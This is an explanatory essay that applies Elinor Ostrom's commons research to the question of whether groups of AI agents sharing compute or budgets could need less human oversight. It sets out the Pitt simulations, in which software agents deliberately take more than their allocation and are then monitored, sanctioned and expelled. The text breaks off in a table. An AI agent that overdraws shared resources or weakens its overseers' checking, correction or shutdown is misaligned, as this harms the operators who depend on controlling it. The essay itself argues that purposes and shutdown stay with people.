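# Self-governing commons and whether AI agents can do with less outside oversight

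## What Ostrom found, and what is being compared with it

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource shared by many users, where what one user takes is no longer available to the others and it is hard to keep anyone out. Fishing grounds, pastures, forests and irrigation canals are the usual examples. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying groups that had looked after such resources for generations under rules they made and enforced themselves. She received the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for this work in 2009. She found eight conditions that the long-lasting groups shared.

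Groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that choose their own actions over many steps, now also share resources such as processor time and money. Could such groups meet Ostrom's conditions, and would people then need to check on them less? The answer depends partly on what the villagers and farmers Ostrom studied did, and partly on how much of the work of overseeing an AI system resembles guarding a canal.

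### Hardin's pasture

Ostrom set out to answer the biologist Garrett Hardin's argument that freedom in a commons "brings ruin to all." In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagines a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from selling the animal, a gain of nearly +1, but the loss from the overgrazing it causes is shared by every herdsman, so his part is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and he and the other herdsmen keep adding more for the same reason until the pasture fails.

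Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, gives a numerical example of this with two herders who share a meadow. The meadow can feed a certain number of animals through the season. If each herder grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they like, each earns nothing. If only one limits their herd to half, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11.

| One herder's profit | The other holds back | The other overgrazes |
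| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back | 10 | −1 |
| Overgrazes | 11 | 0 |

In both columns, a herder earns one unit more by overgrazing. Two sensible herders therefore both overgraze and earn 0 each, although they would earn 10 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The herder who earns 11 is free-riding, which means he benefits from his neighbour's restraint without showing any himself.

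For pastures, Hardin's 1968 essay proposed private property, "or something formally like it". For air and water, which are hard to fence, it proposed coercive laws or taxes. The essay is a little looser than the choice between private ownership and state control that readers usually remember. It recommends "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", which could fairly describe villagers setting their own fines. But Hardin's examples were taxes, parking fines and laws against robbing banks, and by 1978, as Ostrom points out, he was naming only two alternatives, private enterprise and socialism. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that, judging by his critics, his biggest mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged", since ruin was inevitable only where nobody managed the commons. He still recognised only two kinds of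 managed commons, socialism and free enterprise.

Ostrom accepted that the trap exists but objected to treating it as inescapable. The prisoners in the original dilemma cannot change the rules because they are in jail, but herders who share a meadow can sometimes change theirs. She also thought that both standard remedies looked better in theory than in practice.

Suppose a government agency fines anyone who overgrazes 2 units. If the agency never makes mistakes, overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour earns 11 − 2 = 9, which is less than 10, and both herders hold back. But a distant agency will make mistakes. If it judges each herder correctly 70 per cent of the time, it fines seven in ten overgrazers and three in ten herders who held back. Holding back beside a restrained neighbour then earns 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 on average, and overgrazing earns 11 − 1.4 = 9.6. Both herders overgraze again,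 and after the fines each averages −1.4, which is worse than having no agency. With these payoffs, the agency must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for holding back to earn more than overgrazing.

Fencing the meadow into two privately owned halves works well if grass grows evenly. But if rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, the fence can leave one herder with nothing while the other has fodder to spare.

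Ostrom's alternative was to let the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. In her version, neither signs unless they split the grazing and the cost of enforcement equally. Each then earns 10 minus half that cost, so the deal is worth signing as long as each one's share of the cost is below 10. If the talks fail, both get 0, the same as before. The herders also know the meadow because they use it every year, and each has a reason to watch the other. She offered this as one solution among several and said that it can fail, for instance when the herders misjudge how many animals the meadow can support or when their monitoring breaks down.

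### Törbel and Valencia

Other scholars had already done much of the fieldwork needed to learn whether real people manage this. Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University compiled a bibliography of case studies with nearly 5,000 entries from anthropology, history, rural sociology and half a dozen other disciplines. From these she picked only cases where the resource was renewable, lay within one country, and was used by between 50 and 15,000 people who depended on it heavily for their income. The users could do serious harm to one another but not major harm to anyone else. That last restriction complicates a comparison with AI agents, whose mistakes can easily harm people outside the group.

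One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. The villagers own their fields and gardens privately and share the high summer pasture, the forests and the irrigation system. In 1483 the village's residents signed articles setting up an association to regulate the shared land. A newcomer who bought a plot in the village got no grazing rights with it. A 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter.

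A local official enforced the winter rule and kept half of every fine he levied. His job was not hard, because all the cows go up to the herdsmen together and someone has to count them anyway to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. The citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to elect the officers who hire the herdsmen, fine people for misuse and organise repairs to the paths and huts. Owners with more cattle on the mountain usually owe more days of work. Ostrom reports that the land has stayed productive for centuries.

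In Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, the temptation was greater, since water taken out of turn might save a whole season's crop. In 1435, 84 irrigators met in a monastery to approve written rules for two canals that were already old. For most of the year, when water is low, farmers take it in a fixed order from the head of the canal to the tail. Each may take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. A farmer who has not opened his gate when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most need get water first.

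The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must himself farm land on that canal. He hires ditch-riders to patrol it. The farmers also do much of the watching themselves, because the one whose turn is next waits near his gate and has every reason to notice if the man ahead of him overruns his turn.

Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals take part, and there are no lawyers. The presiding officer questions the people involved. The syndic of the canal where the dispute arose stays out of the decision, and the others decide on the spot, setting any fine by that canal's own rules. Onlookers, many of them farmers, hear all of it.

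The best evidence on fines comes from nearby Castellón, which ran a very similar system. Its surviving fine books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The rules allowed heavy penalties, but people paid a few pennies at most, depending on the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and, probably, the offender's means.

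Ostrom used the same books to estimate how often people cheated. Roughly 1,000 households took about 25 turns each a year, which gave them about 25,000 chances in total to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. This figure is rough because it depends on an approximate count of households and a guess about the length of a rotation, and the guards certainly missed some thefts. Even if there were four times as many thefts, farmers passed up nearly 97 per cent of their chances.

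### The eight principles

Ostrom had hoped to find particular rules that went with success, and there were none. Looking back in a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she described weeks of rereading cases and redoing statistics before it occurred to her to look for something more general than a rule. She then checked whether the failed groups had the same features, since a feature that turned up everywhere would explain nothing. She named the results design principles, though she doubted that any irrigator or fisher had ever had them consciously in mind. In plain words, they are:

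1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Törbel's refusal to sell grazing rights along with land is an example.
2. Rules that suit the place, with burdens in proportion to benefits. Valencia's turns lengthen or shorten with the crop's needs, and in Törbel the work owed rises with the number of cattle.
3. A say in the rules. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
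4. Monitoring. The people who watch the resource and its users are users themselves, or else answer to them, as the ditch-riders do through an elected syndic.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.
6. Cheap, quick and local ways to settle disputes. Valencia had its Thursday court. In some other cases the arrangements were informal, and the group's leaders simply dealt with quarrels themselves.
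7. Freedom to organise. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested enterprises, for resources that belong to something larger. Small groups run their own affairs inside bigger ones that handle what they cannot. Each Valencian canal has its own officers and fines, while the syndics decide together when low-water procedures begin across all seven.

At first, the monitoring principle seems to assume away the problem it addresses. Catching a thief takes the watcher's time and may end a friendship, while the benefit goes to everybody, so each person has a reason to leave it to someone else. Ostrom thought that the burdens and rewards of watching in these groups differed from what theorists had supposed. Good rules make watching easy, as they do for the farmer waiting at his gate. Watchers were often rewarded, too. In Castellón, the accuser received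 a third of the fine.

Monitoring also lets members see whether others are keeping the rules. Ostrom argued that most members comply on condition that most others do, since nobody wants to be the only one who holds back. A farmer who walks the canal and finds no theft learns that his own restraint is not wasted, which gives him reason to continue. A group that stops monitoring also loses the information its members need to keep trusting one another to comply.

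The tiny fines make sense for the same reason. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom treated the first penalty mainly as a way to tell the offender that his neighbours had noticed, that they would notice others as well, and that they were still willing to trust him. A severe fine on someone who normally obeyed and broke a rule in a desperate week would mostly cause resentment. Groups kept the heavier penalties, up to banishment, for people who went on breaking the rules.

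Ostrom reports that outside authorities played no part in day-to-day enforcement in her lasting cases, but none of these cases was isolated from the state. The Swiss pasture associations, for example, sit inside villages, cantons and a federal state that accept them as legitimate. Self-governance in her sense means that the users of a resource make, monitor and enforce their own rules, which they can do with a government in the background. She called her list speculative and would not yet say that any item was strictly necessary. Later researchers have tested it on many more groups.

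### Agents, modules and the people over them

An AI agent usually has a language model at its core, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. It is an agent because it acts, checks the result and acts again. An agent fixing a software bug, for example, will read the code, change a file, run the tests, see what failed and try something else. The person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it is its operator.

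A module is a component of one AI system, such as a planner that breaks a job into steps or a critic that scores drafts, and has no user or task of its own. Hardin's pasture fits agents working for rival operators better than it fits modules. Two such agents are in roughly the same position as the two herders, because each operator gains if its own agent takes more. A planner and a critic inside one system serve the same job. They may still compete, say over how much processing each of them uses, but only because of how someone designed or trained the system.

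Ostrom's examples of common-pool resources included mainframe computers, where processing used by one person is unavailable to others. The compute that AI agents run on, meaning processor time and memory, therefore fits her definition. So does a budget that several agents share, or an online tool that accepts a limited number of requests a minute.

Shared code fits less neatly, because an agent that reads a file leaves it intact for everyone else. But an agent can leave the code in a worse state, with a hasty patch that saves it effort now and makes more work for other agents later. This resembles pollution, which Hardin treated as the commons in reverse because the harm comes from what people put in instead of what they take out.

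Outside oversight means the checking, correction and limits that people, or systems that are not members of the group, impose on AI agents. It is several jobs, and a group might be able to take over one of them without being fit for another:

- Setting purposes: deciding what the agents are for and what they must never do.
- Routine checking: reading logs, testing the work, and watching what each agent takes from the shared budget.
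- Correcting: undoing a bad action, changing an agent's instructions, or retraining the model underneath.
- Stopping: cutting off one agent's access, or shutting down the whole group.

Routine checking is close to what the ditch-riders did, and the Thursday court did some correcting. The other two jobs have weaker counterparts in Ostrom's cases. The people of Törbel lived off their pasture, so nobody had to tell them what it was for. A commons could banish one of its own members, but that is different from an outsider being able to close the whole group down.

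People want less outside oversight mainly because human reviewers are slow and expensive compared with agents, which can work in large numbers around the clock. Requiring a reviewer to approve every step uses up much of the time the agents save.

Ostrom's theory also informs a separate question, easily confused with this one, of how people should govern the ingredients of AI. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sorts institutions by the resource they hold in common (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, or energy) and by which of Ostrom's eight functions they perform. His examples include data trusts, in which a trustee manages pooled data on behalf of the people it came from, and EuroHPC, the European initiative that pools publicly funded supercomputing. In these arrangements, people and organisations make the rules, and AI is what they govern.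 Both questions can arise over one machine. When universities vote on how to divide a supercomputer's hours among themselves, they are running a commons of Garrido-Merchán's kind. The question about self-governing agents is whether the agents running on one university's hours could ration those hours among themselves and catch any agent that takes too much.

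## How well the conditions hold up in studies of people

Since 1990, researchers have tested Ostrom's list on many more fisheries, forests and canals, mostly by tallying the results of case studies. Others have put students and villagers into artificial commons and changed one rule at a time, and a few have run randomised trials with real communities. The case studies cover all eight principles but are poor at separating cause from effect. The experiments do this better, but only for some of the principles.

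### Counting the cases

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) scored 91 studies published since Ostrom's book from 1, for strong evidence or argument against her principles, to 5, for strong support. The average was 3.73. Most of the criticism came from nine studies that argued mainly from theory, which averaged 2.33. Case studies, statistical studies and syntheses each averaged 3.5 or more.

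The reviewers also took 77 separate cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each community had clearly succeeded or failed at looking after its resource, and which principles it met. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven conditions. For example, they split "clear boundaries" into whether everyone knows who the users are and whether everyone knows where the resource ends. Few reports covered all eleven conditions, so each row below uses a different subset of 22 to 63 cases.

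| Condition | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear who the users are | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Benefits in proportion to burdens | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Users have a say in the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
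| Someone monitors | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Cheap, quick dispute settlement | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Freedom to organise | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Every condition was associated with success. The strongest association was with monitors who are users themselves or answer to users. Of the 28 communities that had such monitors, 27 succeeded. Proportional burdens came next. Nested enterprises had the weakest association, and the only one that was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though it missed narrowly. Graduated sanctions, probably the best-known item on Ostrom's list, ranked in the lower half.

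Two forests in Nepal show why it might matter who the monitors answer to. In Jylachitti, the users hired two watchmen, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and the users had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people in Dhulikhel were taking too much from the forest. But the Dhulikhel municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always been allowed to collect. The two forests therefore differed in at least two of Ostrom's conditions, and we can't determine from this comparison which one led to the overharvesting.

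### Which combinations go with success

Scoring the conditions one at a time doesn't show whether a community needs several of them together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) studied this question in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, using 69 of the same cases, which they recoded from scratch. Under their stricter definition of success, the resource had to be in good shape and the users also had to be free of serious conflict and distrust. By that standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed.

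Communities that succeeded met 8.7 of the eleven conditions on average, and those that failed met 4.3. Among communities that met fewer than six, 30 per cent of the irrigation systems, 20 per cent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. Among those that met more than nine, 86 per cent of the irrigation systems, 83 per cent of the forests and all of the fisheries succeeded.

Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that led to success. The method treats each case as a row of yes-or-no answers and uses Boolean algebra to find the smallest sets of answers that go with an outcome. It needs complete data, which only 27 of the 69 cases had. In those 27, no single condition was enough for success, but four different combinations led to it. Most of these combinations included clear boundaries around the resource, proportional burdens,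 accountable monitors and a way to settle disputes, along with five or six other conditions.

I would not lean hard on the exact sets.

Eleven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2,048 ways, and 27 cases can cover at most 27 of them. To check their results, Baggio and colleagues reran the analysis twice on all 69 cases, once with every gap filled in as "absent" and once as "present", and the sets of conditions changed. The two halves of Ostrom's second principle, rules that suit the place and burdens in proportion to benefits, held up best. Both were common in successes and rare in failures, whatever the resource. Baggio and colleagues ranked graduated sanctions third, well above their place in the earlier count. The case reports lacked information about sanctions in 21 of the 69 cases, so neither ranking is secure.

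The importance of each condition also depended on the type of resource. Clear rules about who may use a resource mattered most for resources that move around, such as tuna. Monitoring mattered more for forests and canals, where it is also easier. A farmer at the end of a canal who gets no water only has to look upstream to find out why, while nobody can watch a whole stretch of open sea.

Ostrom warned against treating any arrangement as a cure for every commons, and Baggio and colleagues complain that readers have often used her principles that way. Ostrom later wrote that the term "best practices" might have confused people less than "design principles". Cox and colleagues point out that a government that applied the list everywhere as a blueprint could break the second principle, because the rules would no longer suit local conditions.

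### Cause and effect in the case studies

Findings on guards show how hard these correlations are to interpret. One statistical study of forests in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya, found better conditions where villagers had hired a guard for more months of the year. A later study of 95 community forests in India, by Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre, found that forests with guards were in worse condition. According to Cox and colleagues, Agrawal and Chhatre concluded that villagers tend to hire guards once their forest is already in poor condition.

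The same problem can make a condition seem more effective than it is. A community with a healthy forest can afford watchmen and has less to quarrel about. People who already trust one another may find it easier both to write rules and to hold back, so a study could credit the rules with an effect of the trust. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued something close to this in 1992. They thought that each of Ostrom's successful groups was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", and that this was why the groups could meet her conditions at all. If Singleton and Taylor are right, copying the rules into a group without those ties would achieve much less.

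Deciding whether a condition holds can also be somewhat circular. In Endabeg, a Tanzanian village with badly managed grazing land, residents belonged to a village assembly with the power to make decisions. The researcher who studied the village judged the assembly ineffective, and Cox and colleagues cite Endabeg as a place where residents had no effective say in the rules. In Maharashtra, in western India, three forest communities had graduated penalties on paper, but only the successful one strictly applied them. These readings are sensible, but if a condition counts only when it works, it will go with success almost by definition. The researchers making these judgements also usually knew whether each community had succeeded.

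Ostrom's best-known cases were survivors, but she compared them with failures, and the later reviews contain nearly as many failures as successes, which reduces the worry about survivorship bias. The evidence still leaves out groups that nobody wrote about, such as users who never organised or whose association lapsed. Cox and colleagues also recorded no outcome for cases with mixed or unclear results, which probably makes the contrast in their table sharper than it would be across all communities.

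Nearly all of these groups were also local, and their members expected to go on living near the resource. Edella Schlager, a colleague of Ostrom's, analysed 33 organised groups of inshore fishers and found that 30 admitted only people who lived nearby. Cooperation often weakens when members are less tied to the place. A study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where farmers had closer links to towns and markets. Cox and colleagues suspect that several principles would also apply to larger systems, but they did not study any such systems and say they are uncertain.

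### A commons made of tokens

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which group gets which rules. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used this control in *Covenants with and without a Sword* to test the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that agreements are only words unless someone can enforce them.

Eight people sat at separate terminals. In each round, every person had either 10 or 25 tokens to divide between two investments. One paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other was the commons, where each token paid 23 − 0.25X cents if the group had put in X tokens in total.

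The group earns the most when the commons holds 36 tokens, each paying 14 cents. If a player with four tokens there adds a fifth, the payment per token drops to 13.75 cents. Her five tokens earn 68.75 cents, where four earned 56. The fifth token would have earned 5 cents in the safe investment, so she comes out 7.75 cents ahead. But the other players' 32 tokens each pay a quarter of a cent less, a loss of 8 cents. The others lose slightly more than she gains, so the group is worse off, as on Hardin's pasture. If every player reasons this way, each ends up with 8 tokens in the commons, for a total of 64, and each token pays only 7 cents.

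The results below are for players with 25 tokens, who faced the greater temptation. A score of 100 per cent means the group earned as much as it could from the commons beyond what the safe investment would have returned, and zero means it did no better than if nobody had used the commons.

| Rules of the experiment | Share of the possible gain | After paying for fees and fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
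| No talking, no fines | −3% | no fines |
| Talking before each round | 62% | no fines |
| Fines, no talking | 39% | improvement wiped out |
| One talk, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Group agrees on its own fines | 93% | 90% |

Silent groups with 25 tokens did slightly worse than if they had left the commons alone. Those with 10 tokens reached 37 per cent, close to the prediction calculated above.

Players with 10 tokens got close to 100 per cent once they could meet before each round, although standard game theory predicts that talking makes no difference when nobody can enforce a promise. They broke their agreements only 19 times in 368 chances, or about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for players with 25 tokens. Players chose in private and saw only the group's total afterwards, so they could not tell who had cheated. They scolded the unknown cheat anyway, with remarks like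 "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and this was often enough to make the person keep to the agreement again.

In the version with fines, a player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. Players fined one another so much that the cost cancelled out what the group had gained, although theory predicted that nobody would issue fines, since the punisher pays and everyone benefits. Most fines fell on people who had overused the commons, but some players who had been fined seem to have taken revenge on light users they suspected of fining them.

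The best results came when players who had been through the fining experiment returned and could decide whether to have fines, and how large. Four of six groups agreed on a plan, with fines between 10 cents and a dollar, and broke it only 4 per cent of the time. The two groups that did not agree got 56 per cent of the possible gain, and their rate of overuse was 42 per cent. This is encouraging for self-governance, but there were only six groups, and the players who agreed on a plan may have been more cooperative to begin with. The comparison between groups that could talk and groups that could not avoids this second problem, because the experimenters chose who could talk.

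Later work has mostly supported the finding about talk. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas ran similar experiments in rural Colombian schoolhouses with more than 200 people who used local forests, and they behaved much as the students had. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by a team that included Ostrom. Players moved avatars around a screen to collect tokens, which was closer to real harvesting, and communication again did better than penalties. *The Mode of Communication*, a more recent paper, lists communication among the most robust influences on how people use a shared resource in the laboratory.

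### Who gets fined, and how heavily

Many experiments on punishment use a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot rather than how much to take out. *Punish and Voice* compares groups that could send messages about how others should behave, groups that could punish, and groups that could do both. In rounds 16 to 20, average contributions were 9.90 with messages, 10.65 with punishment and 14.46 with both, though the evidence that the three groups differed was fairly weak (p = 0.07). When the experimenters took both options away for the last ten rounds, average contributions fell to 5.05 in the groups that had only sent messages, 3.75 in those that had only punished and 9.08 in those that had done both. It looks as if people who had both options learned a norm that partly outlasted the threat of punishment.

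*The Hard Problem of Cooperation* argues that giving players a button that takes money from others does not create an institution in Ostrom's sense, because an institution also needs shared rules about when to press it. The fines in Castellón followed such rules, but most laboratory punishment does not, so its failures are stronger evidence against unregulated peer punishment than against Ostrom's account.

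Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with students in 16 cities. Players everywhere punished people who contributed little. But in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, players who gave as much as their punishers, or more, were punished about as heavily as those who gave less. Where this was common, the option to punish raised cooperation little or not at all. Punishment of these contributors was heavier where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak, so a result from one group of people may not hold for another.

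Hiring an enforcer is one way to reduce feuds. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, let players choose between punishing others themselves and paying into a fund that did it for them. The fund cost money even when nobody misbehaved. Most players still chose it, provided that it also punished those who cooperated but left the punishing to others. The fund did a simplified version of the ditch-riders' job, and the result suggests that people will pay for an enforcer if nobody can get out of paying.

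None of this tests whether penalties should start small, and experiments on that question have mixed results. Beckenkamp and Ostmann found in 1999 that medium penalties reduced overuse of a shared resource, while heavier ones could increase it, possibly because players thought them unfair. Ostrom worried about roughly this kind of resentment. But light penalties can also fail. When Cárdenas and two colleagues imposed a limit on harvests and enforced it weakly, people kept to it in the first rounds, then stopped as they learned how small the penalty for breaking it was in practice.

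*Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) compared the two directly, but with simulated players. Strict punishment produced more cooperation when players interacted only with their neighbours, and graduated punishment did better when they met at random. This is weak evidence about villagers, who are neighbours but also talk, remember and forgive. *Learning from regulatory failure* is closer to Ostrom's view of penalties. University students shared a simulated foraging ground, and some groups received guidance based on her ideas about restorative justice, which aims to repair relations with an offender as well as to punish. The guidance helped inexperienced groups build better enforcement systems, but it had several parts, and the size of the first fine was at most one of them.

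### Watching real forests

Outside the laboratory, most of the good evidence concerns monitoring. Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005) studied 178 groups of forest users and found that regular monitoring was associated with forests in better condition, even after controlling for the users' dependence on the forest, whether they had a formal organisation, and the strength of their social ties. A forester judged the forests' condition, so the result does not depend on the users' opinions of their own work. But the finding is a correlation and does not establish the direction of causation.

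Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) ran an experiment with members of 49 forest groups in Ethiopia, using a game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests better and spent more time on patrol. This supports Ostrom's account of why people watch one another, but it does not settle cause and effect, since living in a well-run group might make someone a conditional cooperator.

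Randomised trials avoid that problem. Tara Slough and colleagues ran a coordinated set in six countries, which the University of Michigan lists as Brazil, Costa Rica, Peru, Uganda, Liberia and China. The teams introduced monitoring by community members in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. According to *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a brief from EGAP, a network of researchers who run such trials, monitoring significantly reduced use of the shared resource and left users more satisfied with it and better informed about how to manage it, though the effects were modest.

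Although the effects were modest, this may be the most useful single result for anyone hoping to apply Ostrom's work, because the monitoring helped even though outsiders had suggested it. In Törbel and Valencia, the communities had developed their own monitoring over centuries. The modest effects also suggest that other things successful communities have in common explain much of the large differences in the case reviews.

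### Which conditions have causal support

Monitoring has the strongest causal evidence of the conditions on Ostrom's list, because it has worked in randomised trials in real communities. But those trials compared community monitoring with none. The case reviews linked success most closely to having monitors who answer to the users, and the trials did not compare such monitors with ones who answer to someone else.

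Communication has even more experimental support, although it is not one of the eight principles. People in a village can take it for granted. It is closest to the third principle, a say in the rules, since people can hardly make rules together without talking. Most of the evidence that choosing their own rules helps people, beyond the benefit of talking, comes from the six groups that could set their own fines.

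Penalties clearly change behaviour, and they produce a net gain more reliably when people have talked first. The case for starting with small penalties rests mostly on field studies and on Ostrom's reasoning about resentment. Some experiments also support proportional burdens. Baggio and colleagues cite laboratory irrigation games in which inequality strongly affected how well players worked together.

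The evidence for clear boundaries, local dispute settlement, freedom to organise and nested enterprises is almost entirely correlational. Some of it would be hard to improve, because a researcher can randomly assign monitors to villages but can't randomly assign a century of tolerance from the state or a federation of neighbouring canals. *Playing nice in the sandbox*, a laboratory study of groups whose members differ from one another, recommends testing mechanisms found in the laboratory with real users, and then in large randomised trials, before basing policy on them. Monitoring is the only one of Ostrom's conditions that has been tested in such trials.

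## The view that AI agents can govern themselves

Jeremy Pitt of Imperial College London and his colleagues have argued for more than a decade that software agents can look after a shared resource by following Ostrom's principles. Their simulated agents are far simpler than today's AI agents. Each is a short program with a handful of possible actions and no language model. But the researchers spell out the rules in enough detail that more capable agents could follow them too.

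### Why leave it to the agents

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) start from systems such as cloud computing, sensor networks and electricity grids where households both produce and use power. Agents with different owners join these systems and draw on a common pool of processor time, battery charge or energy. Decisions come too fast and too often for a human operator to make.

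They also reject the two standard remedies for a commons. Dividing the pool into private shares would close the system to newcomers, and a central controller would defeat the purpose of a distributed system, which leaves Ostrom's alternative. They expect some agents to break the rules, on purpose or by mistake, and they care more about keeping the arrangement going than about finding the best allocation.

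This argument mainly concerns routine checking and correcting, where speed matters most. It gives no reason to let agents decide what the system is for, or to give up the ability to shut it down. It is also weaker for the modules of a single AI system, because their one designer could simply write a central scheduler.

Pitt still holds the view. In their lecture slides *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) call self-governance "a viable alternative to privatisation or centralisation". Like Ostrom, they accept that Hardin's tragedy can happen but deny that it is inevitable.

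### One round of the rules

Pitt and colleagues expressed six of the eight principles in the Event Calculus, a logic for reasoning about events. In this logic, an event makes a statement true, and it stays true until another event makes it false. For example, if a gatekeeper admits agent A at time 3, A is a member from then until someone expels it.

Suppose A wants 60 units from a pool when the ration is 40. A round then goes like this:

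1. Admission. A applies to join. A member acting as gatekeeper admits it, either because A meets set criteria, such as a low number of past offences, or at the gatekeeper's own discretion.
2. Claims. A claims 60 units. Each member can make one claim a round, unless it is under suspension. An outsider can send the same message, but it has no effect.
3. Allocation. A member acting as head divides the pool by the rule in force. Under a queue, the head serves agents in order until the pool runs out. Under rationing, an agent gets its claim or the ration, whichever is smaller, so A gets 40. The head has an obligation to grant valid claims.
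4. Monitoring. Nothing physically stops A from taking 60 units anyway, and it does. A member acting as monitor sees this and reports it to the head. The monitor also reports how much is left in the pool.
5. Sanction. The head records one offence and suspends A's right to make claims. It can lift the suspension later, but the offence stays on A's record. In the simplest version, a second offence can lead to expulsion.
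6. Appeal. A can appeal to the head. If the appeal succeeds, the head lifts the sanction and removes the offence from the record.
7. Change of rule. The head opens a ballot on whether to keep rationing or switch to a queue. Each member votes once, and the head must declare the result that the votes produce. Members can also vote on how to count the votes.

The logic distinguishes between what an agent can physically do, what it has the power to do, and what it has permission to do. A gatekeeper with discretion has the power to expel any member, but is permitted to do so only when that member's offences have reached the limit. If it expels a member with a clean record, the expulsion still takes effect, but the gatekeeper has broken a rule. The software can therefore represent an official who abuses its office, which a simple list of allowed actions could not.

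The appeal in step 6 is weaker than the one in Valencia because the head who imposes the sanction also hears the appeal. In Valencia, the syndic involved stayed out of the decision. Pitt and colleagues call their procedure simple. Their monitor is completely reliable, and they say a fuller procedure would allow for one that makes mistakes.

The members also can't change every rule. Pitt and colleagues kept the head's role fixed, in line with Ostrom's observation that people change some rules while leaving others in place. There may also be a logical reason for caution. Pitt and Mertzani cite Peter Suber's thesis that a system of rules that can rewrite itself without limit will end in contradiction, but they leave open whether this applies to self-governing agents.

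### What happened in the simulations

To test the rules, Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders with a pool of up to 10,000 units. Each member wanted an average of 50 units in nine rounds out of ten, so together they wanted about 4,500 a round. The pool's refill rate changed every 50 rounds and was sometimes below 3,500, so members had to take less than they wanted in lean periods. Half of the outsiders stole from the pool. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 100 times, for up to 500 rounds each time.

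In the easiest version, every member obeyed the rules. Groups that only guarded their boundary emptied the pool after about 140 rounds. Of the groups that also had a rule for dividing it, a fifth lasted more than twice as long. When the members could vote on that rule, all 100 groups survived and collected 99.5 per cent of the most they could have taken, compared with 39 per cent without the vote.

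This result is weaker support for giving members a say than it appears, because the comparison changed both who chose the rule and how often. The members voted every round. Without the vote, an outside party chose the rule by the same reasoning, but only once every 50 rounds. An outside party that reviewed the rule every round might have done just as well, so the result supports frequent decisions more clearly than decisions by the members.

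In the harder version, members could take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and half of them did. Others took the wrong amount by accident. When nobody monitored the members, four-fifths of the groups emptied the pool before round 140, and the rest lasted little more than 300 rounds. Monitoring with expulsion for a first offence saved most of the pools, but each group expelled far more than 50 members, many for honest mistakes.

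Graduated sanctions worked much better. An offender lost its right to claim for five rounds, then ten, then 15, and the group expelled it only after that. No pool ran dry, and many more members stayed. Appeals kept more members in the group, although a few pools failed early because deliberate offenders sometimes won their appeals and had less reason to change. The groups collected 38 per cent of the possible total without any of these measures, 50 per cent with monitoring, 77 per cent when they added graduated sanctions, and 79 per cent when they also added appeals.

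Each monitoring check on a member also used up 50 units of the pool, as much as a typical claim. The next table shows how much of the possible total the groups collected with different amounts of monitoring, when there were no accidents and a first offence meant expulsion.

| Members checked each round | All members obey | Half the members take too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 30% |
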